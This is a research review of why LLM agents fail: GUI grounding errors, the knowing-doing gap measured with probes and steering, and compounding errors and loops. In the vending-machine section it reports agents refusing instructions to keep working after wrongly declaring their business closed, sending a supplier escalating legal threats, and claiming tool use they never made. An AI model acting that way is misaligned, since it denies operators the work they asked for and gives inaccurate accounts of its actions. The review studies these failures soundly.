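Turning a description such as "the Send button" into a place on the screen is called grounding. In the most direct method, the model writes the coordinates as text, for example "click(1614, 489)", and the scaffold moves the pointer there. If the image and the screen differ in size, the scaffold has to convert the coordinates. For the horizontal position,

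$$x_{\text{screen}} = x_{\text{model}} \times \frac{W_{\text{screen}}}{W_{\text{image}}},$$

where $W$ is the width in pixels. Shao and colleagues found an agent, Clevrr-Computer, that always told the model the screen was 1,920 by 1,080. On a screen 2,560 pixels wide, a model that scaled its answer to the reported size would place a button at 1,500 when it was really at 2,000. The model would have identified the right button, and the click would still land 500 pixels away.

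Of the 40 applications that Shao and colleagues studied, 38% had the model give screen coordinates directly. Others gave the model a list of elements taken from the page's code or from the operating system's accessibility tree, a text description of the screen made for screen readers. The model then picks an element from the list instead of giving coordinates, but it can make other mistakes. For example, one phone agent tried to tap element 70 on a screen that had only 66.

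### Failing to find an element and choosing the wrong one

When an agent clicks in the wrong place, the click alone doesn't show why. *Tactile* (2026) points out that control through screenshots merges the choice of object, the choice of action and the evidence that the action worked. Researchers have used paired questions, stated intentions and conflicting inputs to separate these.

*GUI-Primitives* (2026) uses pairs of questions about the same screenshot. One might ask for the button to the left of a search box, and its twin for the button to the right. If a model confuses left and right, its click should land on the twin's target. Across 994 questions and 19 models, most wrong clicks landed on neither target, so the models were mostly failing to locate the element rather than choosing the wrong one of the pair. A click a few pixels outside the correct button also counts as landing on neither,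 so the result does not distinguish poor aim from a failure to see the button.

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, used the agent's reasoning to distinguish grounding errors from misreadings of the screen. They counted a grounding error only if the reasoning named the right target and the click missed it. They recorded a misunderstanding of the visual state if the agent misread the screen, for example by believing a closed menu was open. A language model assigned the labels, and one run could have several.

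Agents commonly misread the screen and aim poorly, and the share of each error depends heavily on the task. With GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the rate of misunderstandings was 73.1% and the rate of grounding errors, or poor aim, was 27.5%. On WebForge, a set of web tasks, grounding errors were the most common failure, at 70.0%, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the many small targets on web pages.

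Adding full screenshots from similar past tasks to the context slightly reduced misunderstandings on OSWorld, to 69.6%, but raised grounding errors to 36.1%. Small crops around the relevant part of the screen raised task success by a third compared with full screenshots. The paper also reports a gain of 6.8 percentage points. If both figures describe the same comparison, success rose from about 20% to 27%. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, so these rates are not the best that current agents can achieve.

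Models do much better when they only have to find one element. *V2P* (2026) lists a score of 92.1% for GUI-Actor-7B, a specialised model, on ScreenSpot-v2, which tests single clicks. Even at that accuracy, a task requiring ten independent clicks, with no chance to correct a miss, would succeed only 44% of the time. In some of the remaining errors, the model's attention concentrates firmly on a related element with the wrong function, which looks like a wrong choice. In others, it spreads across a cluttered screen or concentrates on an unrelated area, which looks more like a failure to find the target.

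An agent can also read the screen correctly but follow another source that contradicts it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, gave models a screenshot along with the page's underlying text, which they had edited to disagree with the screenshot. In one example, a highlighted control read "Reservations" on the screen and "Budget Truck" in the text. Seven models identified such items correctly 85% to 93% of the time when they had only the screenshot. When they had both sources, the models gave the edited text's answer for 30% to 75% of the items they had read correctly (51% for GPT-5.4).

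When the researchers removed the conflicting value from the text, the models usually went back to the answer on the screen, so the errors did not come from failing to see it. It is less clear that following the text was a mistake, because the prompt was neutral about which source to trust. Such conflicts also occur on live websites, where prices and counters sometimes changed between the capture of the text and the screenshot. Some models followed the outdated text in up to 88% of these cases. The scaffold could help by showing which source is newer, as it could with undated records in a memory store.

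### Is "perception" the right word for text agents?

Several classifications of agent errors include perception as a separate category. Lin and colleagues include text, sound and images in what an agent perceives, and define a perception error as an internal observation that differs from the actual environment. *OSReward* (2026), which covers computer-use agents, separates misreading the screen from planning badly after reading it correctly.

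Treating perception errors as a separate category makes sense when a separate component does the perceiving. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) studies navigation agents with distinct stages for perception, memory, planning and decision, so researchers can compare the perception stage's output with the true scene before planning begins. Screenshot agents are an intermediate case. The vision encoder can lose a small icon before the rest of the model can reason about it, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues' results show that a model can also read an image correctly and then fail to use that reading.

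A text agent has no separate perception stage. A word such as "scheduled" reaches the model as exact tokens, and the same layers that interpret it also help to choose the action. Most of the causes Lin and colleagues list for perception errors, such as faulty cameras and weak image encoders, therefore don't apply. *Aegis* has no perception category. Its three main failure categories are failing to gather information, failing to use it correctly, and running out of turns or tokens.

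It is still useful to separate misreading from bad decisions because, as with the duplicate order, they need different fixes. The distinction is useful when it rests on a test of what the model reports, even if the model has no separate perceptual process.

"Misreading" is therefore a better term than "perception error" for text agents, and it should cover only cases where the model gets an observation's content wrong. The agent that miscalculated the average handling time had collected the right numbers, so unless it copied one incorrectly, its error was in arithmetic. Calling that a perception error would lead the operator to fix the wrong thing.

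## Why do agents choose actions that contradict what they know?

An agent can state a fact correctly and still act against it. For example, the shop's agent writes that 20 boxes are due on Friday and then orders 20 more. Random choice between similarly likely options doesn't explain why the pointless order was one of them. Researchers have studied this knowing-doing gap in gambling games, simulated businesses and mazes. The measured size of the gap depends heavily on what they accept as evidence that the agent knew.

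### Greedy choices in a gambling game

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. The model is shown a set of buttons that give random rewards with different averages, and it has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. It has to balance pressing the best button found so far against trying others that might be better.

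The team tested the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from 2024. Given ten buttons, the smallest model tried only 40% of them and the two larger ones tried 65%, and they rarely tried a new button after the tenth press. Given 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. The team calls it greediness when a model settles on the best of the few options it has tried.

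The smallest model also had a frequency bias: it tended to repeat the action that appeared most often in its context. When the team filled the history with repeated presses of one button, the model chose that button in 96% of cases, however small its reward. The largest model did so in only 14% of cases, but it was still greedy.

To measure the knowing-doing gap, the team asked the largest model to apply a known algorithm, the upper confidence bound (UCB). In its usual form, UCB gives button $i$ the score

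$$\bar{r}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the button's average reward so far, $n_i$ the number of times the agent has pressed it, and $t$ the total number of presses. Suppose that after 20 presses one button has paid 0.5 on average over ten presses, and another 0.3 over two. Their scores are about 1.27 and 2.03, so the algorithm picks the second, because two presses say little about what it really pays. An untried button counts as infinitely promising.

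The model correctly identified the highest-scoring button in 87% of its written rationales. But when the rationale was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction). The greedy choice was defined as the highest-scoring button among those already tried, so it can differ from the correct button only if the correct button is untried. In those cases, the model had worked out that it should try a new button but pressed one it had already tried.

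The action clearly contradicts the reasoning, but it may not have been irrational. UCB uses many presses for exploration, which may not increase the total reward in a short game. With 20 buttons, the 9-billion and 27-billion models lost less reward over the 50 presses than UCB did.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models on their own written reasoning using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. After training, the smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons. With up to ten repetitions in the history, it copied the repeated button in 35% of its choices, down from 70%, but the bias stayed strong when there were many repetitions. Adding a reward for untried buttons during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

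Making the agent try every button once at the start was much simpler and worked better, bringing the largest model close to UCB's performance. The model could evidently choose well once it had the information, and its main weakness was gathering it. The paper also concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but these results are mainly evidence of better exploration, and the 87% and 58% figures came from the largest model, which was not one of the two the team trained.

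### Recent models that name the problem and still lose money

By 2026, a simple preference for familiar options no longer seemed to explain the gap between what agents know and what they do. Deb and Krishnan ran four recent models through their 26-week simulation, in which an agent manages an importer's stock. Six hidden conditions affect the importer's costs: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of a canal. Each week the agent sees noisy signs of these conditions, such as waiting times at the port, and must write down its reasoning before placing an order. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the next week, and each missed sale costs $20.

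The reference policy sees only what the agent sees. It keeps a probability for each possible state of each condition and updates these probabilities weekly by Bayes' rule. It then samples about 200 futures, tests a short list of orders against all of them and places the cheapest. Because it can't see whether the port is congested either, it also makes the unavoidable mistakes that come with uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't count them against the agent.

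The lower reference is a textbook stock rule that ignores all the signs. Each week it orders enough to bring the total stock, including goods in transit, up to a fixed target of about 93 units. The skill score places the agent's total cost $C$ between the two references:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

In one simulated half-year, the rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so the model's skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means the agent would have saved money by following the simple rule.

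A low skill score could still come from poor inference or poor action, so the paper adds two measures based on the written reasoning. Detection lag is the number of weeks between the start of a problem and the agent's first mention of it. The knowing-doing rate is the share of weeks in which the agent correctly named a current problem and ran out of stock anyway. The four models ran once each on 50 different half-years:

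| Model | Problems named | Average lag, weeks | Skill | Half-years cheaper than the rule | Knowing-doing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 | 26% |

The models were about equally good at noticing problems, and the two that noticed fastest spent the most. When a port stayed congested for weeks while demand rose, the knowing-doing rate reached 34% to 43%.

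The knowing-doing rate is hard to interpret. Every model ran out of stock more often in the bad weeks it had diagnosed than in those it had missed (34% versus 19% for Claude), probably because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. And the rate doesn't capture failures where agents keep the shelves full by overspending, as DeepSeek and Grok seem to have done.

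The agents' spending is better evidence. Claude did worse than the rule in nine half-years, excluding one in which the rule beat even the reference policy. In each of the nine, its air freight alone cost more than the gap between its result and the rule's. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so Claude was overreacting to real problems. GPT-5.4 named price spikes and quality failures in its reasoning but did too little about them. In 87% of the half-years with a price spike, it never locked in its freight rate, and in 63% of those with quality failures, it never ordered an inspection.

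Some of these failures may be failures of inference. In one run, Claude recognised in week 16 that the port was congesting. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit. Those units were stuck behind the same congestion, which suggests Claude misjudged when they would arrive. Deb and Krishnan instead treat this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis. The grading model gave agents credit for naming a problem, whether or not they estimated how long it would last.

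DeepSeek's response to a two-week canal closure raises the same question. The agent fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more when 117 were already on the way. That was almost ten weeks' supply at normal demand. It might have ordered so much because it believed the canal would stay shut for months, but the name of the problem alone doesn't show what it expected.

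### From observation to belief, and from belief to action

Simple games allow a stricter test, because researchers can calculate both the correct belief and the best action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in three games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability. The prompt gives the payoffs and all past moves, but not this probability. The other two games are a simplified poker and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one who doesn't know a secret word.

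The team studied the step from observation to belief by comparing probes with the models' answers to direct questions. The probes were more accurate in four of the five comparisons, such as estimating an opponent's strategy or hidden card. An evaluation that relies only on a model's answers can therefore underestimate the information in its activations.

That information became less accurate when the model had to combine several steps. When the opponent was one of two types with different strategies, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had separate strategies for two kinds of round. Some results were close to chance when the model had to work out each type's strategy from its payoffs.

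The models also updated their beliefs less accurately as a game went on. Suppose that one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another 40%. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds in favour of the first type should double. More generally, if $b_t(z)$ is the probability given to type $z$ after round $t$, and $\pi_z(a_t)$ the chance that this type would make the move just seen,

$$\log\frac{b_t(z)}{b_t(z')} - \log\frac{b_{t-1}(z)}{b_{t-1}(z')} = \log\frac{\pi_z(a_t)}{\pi_{z'}(a_t)}.$$

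In early rounds, changes in the probe's estimates followed this rule fairly well. By round 10, the correlation had fallen to less than half its starting value, and the changes were usually too small.

To examine the step from belief to action, Sobotka and colleagues calculated how much the model would have earned by choosing the best action for the belief the probe read. Suppose that A pays 6 if the opponent plays A and 2 otherwise, while B pays 3 if the opponent plays A and 5 otherwise. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, A earns 4.8 on average and B earns 3.6. The 70% estimate needn't be exact, because A earns more whenever the true figure is above 50%.

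Acting on the probe's belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This figure exaggerates the gap because the team scored the model on its probabilities for both actions, so even a 2% chance of choosing the worse action counted as a loss. Scoring only the most probable action gave the same overall result, but the average payoffs are more informative. Llama's own play achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice, and acting on the probe's belief would have achieved 96.2% of the rest.

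This test doesn't show that the beliefs themselves were the problem. The team drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one action has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses badly in those games is failing to compare payoffs, regardless of its beliefs about the opponent.

Part of the loss came from a preference for the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. When the researchers swapped the labels, the preference followed the letter, not its position in the list. Writing the belief decoded by the probe into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but did not consistently raise their earnings.

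The prompt told the models to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't work through the payoffs in writing. An agent that can reason before acting may do better. More recent models did better but didn't fully close the gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

### How a choice forms during reasoning

Okcu and colleagues examined what reasoning changes, using the maze agent built on gpt-oss-20b. They compared the moves it made after reasoning with moves it had to make straight from the prompt. For each, they calculated a belief-action gap:

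$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[g(T(s,a))]$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the probes assign to each possible state of the maze, $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$, and $g$ is the value of that state, inferred from the agent's own choices. $R$ is zero if no other move has a higher expected value under $q$ than the one the agent chose.

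The agent's moves became more consistent with the inferred values after reasoning, with the average gap falling from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probes identified the agent's position less accurately (13.1% exact, down from 34.8%). But the team fitted separate sets of values for before and after reasoning. In states not used for fitting, these predicted only 29.2% and 45.2% of moves respectively, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The gap may have fallen partly because the second set of values described the agent better.

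The researchers also cut the reasoning off at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. When they cut it off in the first tenth, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35. In the last quarter, the average was 0.92. They define the commitment point as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes. The model typically reached it about halfway through the reasoning, after changing its preference six times on average. When the text also contained an explicit decision, the preference had usually stopped changing hundreds of tokens earlier.

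New information about the maze explained few of these changes. The team asked the model six questions about the maze before and after each of 682 changes of preference, and an answer went from right to wrong, or the reverse, in only 14 cases. The preferred move went from a good one to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these, all six answers stayed correct. This is stronger evidence of a knowing-doing gap than the agent's three collisions with walls, because the researchers didn't select the cases as illustrations. The six questions may not have covered every fact the model needed, though.

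The model's own reasoning text had a large effect on its choice. The researchers showed it the maze from one decision, followed by part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made in that maze only 13% to 17%. This happened even with only the first tenth of the other reasoning. The transplanted text probably described the other maze in places, so the model may have been relying on false statements in its context rather than on the map.

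Adding one sentence that called the second-choice move correct could also switch the model's preference. It did so in every case where the probability of the model's eventual move was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference only 9.6% of the time. A mistaken conclusion in an agent's reasoning could therefore override a correct observation from earlier in the same context.

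### Better actions that a probe can identify

A probe can also estimate how good each available action is. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-oss-20b in *Represented but Not Used*. In Grid, the agent crosses a map of 25 squares and sees only the squares next to it, but the prompt lists every obstacle found so far. They valued each move by the length of the shortest remaining route, assuming that unseen squares were free of obstacles. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they valued a click on each product by having the agent continue from there 40 times and averaging the final rewards.

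The probes read the model's activations before it had written any reasoning or action. This table shows how often a probe and the agent disagreed about the best action:

| Task and model | Only the probe was right | Only the agent was right |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, gpt-oss-20b | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% |
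| WebShop, gpt-oss-20b | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% |

The Grid probes ranked moves correctly even when the agent had to go around an obstacle instead of straight towards the goal, so they captured more than the goal's direction. The WebShop result is less striking, because simply comparing the words in the product listing and the shopping request already predicted value well.

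The WebShop rates also don't apply to an agent's decisions in general. The team kept only pages on which the model chose different products when they sampled its next click repeatedly, so the rates cover only choices the model was already unsure about. Its preferred product was the better of the two only 49% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found a similar pattern in four small open-weight models. The models either called a tool they did not need or failed to call one they needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. Most of this mismatch arose between the model's internal estimate of whether it needed a tool, as read by a probe, and its action.

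### Does readable information count as knowledge?

A probe may find information that the model never uses to choose an action. Because it is trained on examples labelled with the right answers, a probe may also learn to derive an answer that the model hasn't computed. For the game with two actions, Sobotka and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,600 games. If the model chooses its action using other information, it is misleading to say that it "knew" the answer.

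The same paper gives some reason to take this objection seriously. In its test with two types of opponent, the larger models chose the best action most often in the version where the probes were worst at identifying the type. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have chosen actions directly from the payoffs and past moves, without working out the type.

They reply to the objection that each part of the model that reads the activations starts by taking weighted sums of them, just as a linear probe does. The model's next operation can therefore use whatever the probe finds. If the choice depends on a different and less accurate representation, the model has failed to turn available information into a good action, which is what they mean by a belief-action gap. They add that their payoff comparison doesn't depend on how the model uses its activations, and that the models also failed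 to act optimally on beliefs they had stated in words.

This reply shows that the models used available information poorly, but not that they knew the answer. The model can in principle read any weighted sum, but its training may not have given it the weights to read that one. The payoff comparison doesn't settle this either. A simple predictor that used only the moves listed in the prompt identified the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. Anyone could have estimated the strategy by counting those moves. The model's choice was irrational either way, because the moves were in its context, but it may never have counted them.

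Changing the activations, which is called steering, tests more directly whether the model uses the information. The simplest method adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations, so that they look as they would if the fact were different. In the game with two actions, Sobotka and colleagues found that steering moved the model's choices towards those it made when facing the other strategy. This happened in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, steering had no clear effect on gpt-oss-20b.

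Okcu and colleagues had less success in the maze. Steering the last 12 tokens of reasoning towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random change of equal size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time. They caution that the model may still use the information. The test is also indirect, because the probe at those tokens had measured how settled the choice was, not which move the model preferred.

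Luo and colleagues likewise found that steering along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. They then tried a method they call Natural Value Transport, which learns how activations normally change when the value of an action changes. In Grid, they showed the model pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was blocked in one and free in the other. If $\Delta v_i$ is the change in the estimated values for pair $i$ and $\Delta h_i$ the change in activations, the method finds the matrix $B$ that minimises

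$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ controls a penalty on large entries in $B$. To favour an action, the researchers choose a change in value, $\delta v$, and add $B\,\delta v$ to the activations.

This influenced the models' choices more reliably, especially in later layers, while random changes of the same size did not do so consistently. The team then let the probe pick an action at each step and steered the model towards it. Success in Grid rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for gpt-oss-20b and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. In WebShop, the average reward rose by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

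These gains don't show that the models normally choose by comparing values. Marking a square as blocked changes other things in the activations besides the value of a move, so steering may work by making the model respond as if there were an obstacle. Each Grid result covers only 100 maps. The controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move according to the probe, and if the unsteered runs did not have the same correction, some of the improvement came from that replacement.

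Removing the information would test more directly whether the model uses it. If erasing everything a probe can read about an opponent's strategy did not change the model's choices, the model was probably not using that information. Even then, the probe could still be useful as a warning of a bad action.

A correct statement in the agent's own reasoning is usually better evidence of knowledge than a probe, because the text is in the context when the model chooses its action. The transplant experiment shows that such text can strongly affect the choice. The statement isn't conclusive evidence, because a model's account of its reasoning can differ from the computation behind its action. In the shop, the operator can add "20 boxes are already due on Friday" just before the model's choice and resample the step. If the duplicate orders stop, the model probably hadn't been using the fact, even though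 it was in the context. If they continue, the fault is more likely in how the model weighs ordering against waiting.

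## How does one error grow into a long run of irrational behaviour?

An agent's actions change what it observes next, and its notes change what it remembers, so one mistake can lead to another of a different kind. A duplicate order gives the shop one surplus delivery, but a false note about an order can affect every later decision for which the scaffold retrieves it.

### Four steps from one misread page

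Suppose that on Thursday the shop's agent opens the supplier's website. The crisp order appears as "scheduled", directly below another order marked "cancelled".

| Step | What the agent does | What the memory store then says |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday morning: observation | Reads the crisp order as cancelled | 20 boxes due Friday (correct) |
| Thursday afternoon: memory | Replaces Tuesday's note | The supplier cancelled the crisps (false) |
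| Friday morning: action | Retrieves the new note and orders 20 boxes from a second supplier | The same false note, plus the second order |
| Friday afternoon: observation | Sees the first supplier's 20 boxes arrive and takes them for the second supplier's | The second supplier delivers on the same day (false) |

The second supplier's boxes arrive on Saturday and the shop has 20 too many. The following week, the agent relies on its latest note and waits until Friday to order for the weekend, so the shelves are empty. An operator who saw only the empty shelves would have little reason to look at a web page from eight days earlier.

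Writing the note did more damage than misreading the page. Without the note, the agent might have opened the page again on Friday and read it correctly. The note also recorded a conclusion without the evidence for it, so the model had nothing to check it against. If the note had quoted the page ("website, Thursday: scheduled"), the model could have caught the error in a later call.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family of that name, describes false goals persisting in the notes of an agent that played Pokémon. The scaffold stored the agent's goals and had the model summarise its progress every 100 turns. If a false goal is in the model's context when it writes a summary, it will probably copy the goal into the summary, so the goal can outlast the observation that first suggested it. Every 25 turns, another instance of the model reviewed the agent's play. Such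 a reviewer can catch a false goal only if it has evidence against the goal, such as the current screen, and gives that evidence more weight than the notes.

### The compounding model and its limits

A common way to estimate how errors build up is to assume that each step succeeds independently with probability $p$. A task of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

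Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that an agent completes with probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of 50%, a task can be about 69 steps long when the per-step accuracy $p$ is 0.99, and about 693 when it is 0.999. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. In a test where models added up a list of numbers in one turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, it made about one per 10,000 additions.

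As the team points out, the formula assumes that the agent never corrects an error and that its accuracy never changes. The first assumption makes the formula too pessimistic. Suppose that an agent goes off track with a probability of 1% at each step, but once off track has a fixed chance of recovering at each step:

| Chance of recovering per step | Chance of being on track after 100 steps | Average time off track after an error |
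|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | Permanent |
| 2% | 68% | 50 steps |
| 20% | 95% | 5 steps |

All three agents make their first error at the same rate. The length of an irrational run depends on how quickly the agent recovers, which single-step tests don't measure. The agent can't recover from some errors, such as a mistaken order that the supplier has already shipped.

The second assumption can make the formula too optimistic, because an error can raise the chance of another one.

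### Why errors make further errors likelier

To separate the effect of past errors from the effect of a long input, Sinha and colleagues used a task that required no planning. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

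Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

The researchers then replaced the model's past answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors. When the history had no errors, the largest models they tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even though the number of past turns stayed the same. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Unlike the effect of a long input, it did not shrink in larger models.

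Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its context. This helps when the prompt contains good examples, because the model follows them. But when the examples are the model's own wrong answers, another wrong answer becomes more likely.

Models that reason before answering did not show this self-conditioning effect. Qwen3's reasoning versions kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, and the context did not include the reasoning from earlier turns. Current agents mostly use models that reason, so self-conditioning in this narrow sense may matter less than it did.

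The result doesn't show that reasoning protects an agent from its own false notes, because the word list stayed in the context throughout and the model could work out each update from it. The shop's agent can't tell from the note "the supplier cancelled the crisps" that the order is still open. It has to check the website again, and the note gives it no reason to.

Other remedies had mixed results. Asking models to recheck their previous total at every turn helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and accuracy then fell sharply. Rechecking made almost no difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made mistakes while doing it. Removing old turns from the context helped, but this task needs only the latest total, whereas an agent that dropped its history could lose track of an open order.

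The team also looked for this pattern in other researchers' annotated records of agent failures. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are rough because the team counted descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent can repeat a mistake without the first one causing the second.

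### Late deliveries in a simulated business

Backlund and Petersson's vending-machine runs from early 2025 include several long escalations, most of which began the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived and told its sub-agent to fill the machine. The goods had not arrived yet, so the sub-agent found nothing in stock and reported an error. The agent could have waited a few hours and tried again, but it often concluded that something more serious was wrong.

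In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which effectively ended after about 18 simulated days, the agent also misremembered a rule. The simulation stops if the agent can't pay the $2 daily fee for ten days in a row, but the agent acted as if it would stop after ten days without sales. It announced that it had closed the business. When the daily fee continued, it treated the charge as theft and wrote a report to the FBI. It then answered every instruction to carry on by insisting that the business no longer existed, although it still had $476 of its original $500. Each conclusion followed fairly well from the previous one, since a fee charged to a closed business would be suspicious.

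Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier daily threats of legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent made a similar mistake about a delivery. It later began to write that it was using a tool without calling it, and called no tools for about 1,300 messages.

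One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. More than 800 messages after declaring that its business had failed, it reread a delivery email that had been in its inbox for some time and noticed that the email was dated after its attempt to restock. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

These are selected examples, and each model ran only five times, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of $2,218, well above the $844 of the one person who tried the task, but it made no sales in at least one run.

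Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the agents failed because their input had become too long. For nine models, they compared the average day the history reached its 30,000-token limit with the average day sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its history filled up, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its own filled up. The correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, and they conclude that a growing input can't be the whole explanation.

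The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose history took 111 days to fill, the correlation is 0.81. Even a correlation that high would not show that a full history stops sales, because an agent that does less each day both fills its history later and stops selling later. The gaps between these two events for individual models are better evidence. If sales stop weeks after the input has stopped growing, growth is unlikely to be the immediate cause. Losing old messages could still be a cause, because the scaffold starts dropping them once the history is full.

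In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a longer history than with a shorter one, possibly because a longer history keeps an agent's mistakes in the context for longer.

All these models are now old. *AutoVend* (2026) introduces a newer vending benchmark and describes two successors to the original test. Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and in an Arena version several agents compete. In Deb and Krishnan's stock simulation, which is a different test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 usually beat the simple stock rule. They would have been unlikely to do so if they had often abandoned the business in the third week.

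### Loops and ignored warnings

An agent in a loop repeats an action, or a short series of actions, without making progress. It stays in the loop partly because a failed action often leaves the environment unchanged, so the next observation is the same as the last, and almost the only new information in the context is another copy of the failed action. That copy can make the agent more likely to repeat the action, through self-conditioning or the frequency bias that Schmied and colleagues found in a small model.

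A modest increase in the chance of repetition makes a long loop much more likely. If the shop's agent has a 50% chance of repeating a failed search each time, it will repeat the search at least ten more times in about one run out of 1,000. If past repetitions have raised the chance to 90%, that will happen in about one run out of three.

In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents avoid mistakes that they or other agents have made before. They annotated 1,821 recorded runs from six tasks, including text adventures from the Jericho collection. In those games, a loop means repeating the same action in the same room during a stretch without progress. "Feedback blindness" means repeating an action after the game has given negative feedback on it. The paper classes loops as failures of strategy and feedback blindness as a single-step error, but an agent that repeatedly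 ignores negative feedback can easily end up in a loop.

For each test, the researchers cut off a recorded run just before a known failure and had an agent continue from that point. Agents with no memory of earlier runs usually made the same mistake. The one built on Qwen3-32B avoided the failure in 30.1% of Jericho cases and 15.4% of ALFWorld cases, and the one built on GPT-4.1 avoided it in 31.3% and 18.5%. In Jericho, the mistake then recurred an average of 3.31 times with Qwen3-32B and 1.74 times with GPT-4.1.

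These rates cover every kind of failure, including malformed commands and unexplored exits, not just looping. The scoring was also strict. For a single-step error, one matching response from the game at any later point in the run counted as a failure to avoid it, and Jericho runs averaged 96 steps. The researchers checked their automatic scores against cases on which a person and a language model agreed. The scores were right 81.8% of the time overall, but only 74.2% for strategy failures such as loops.

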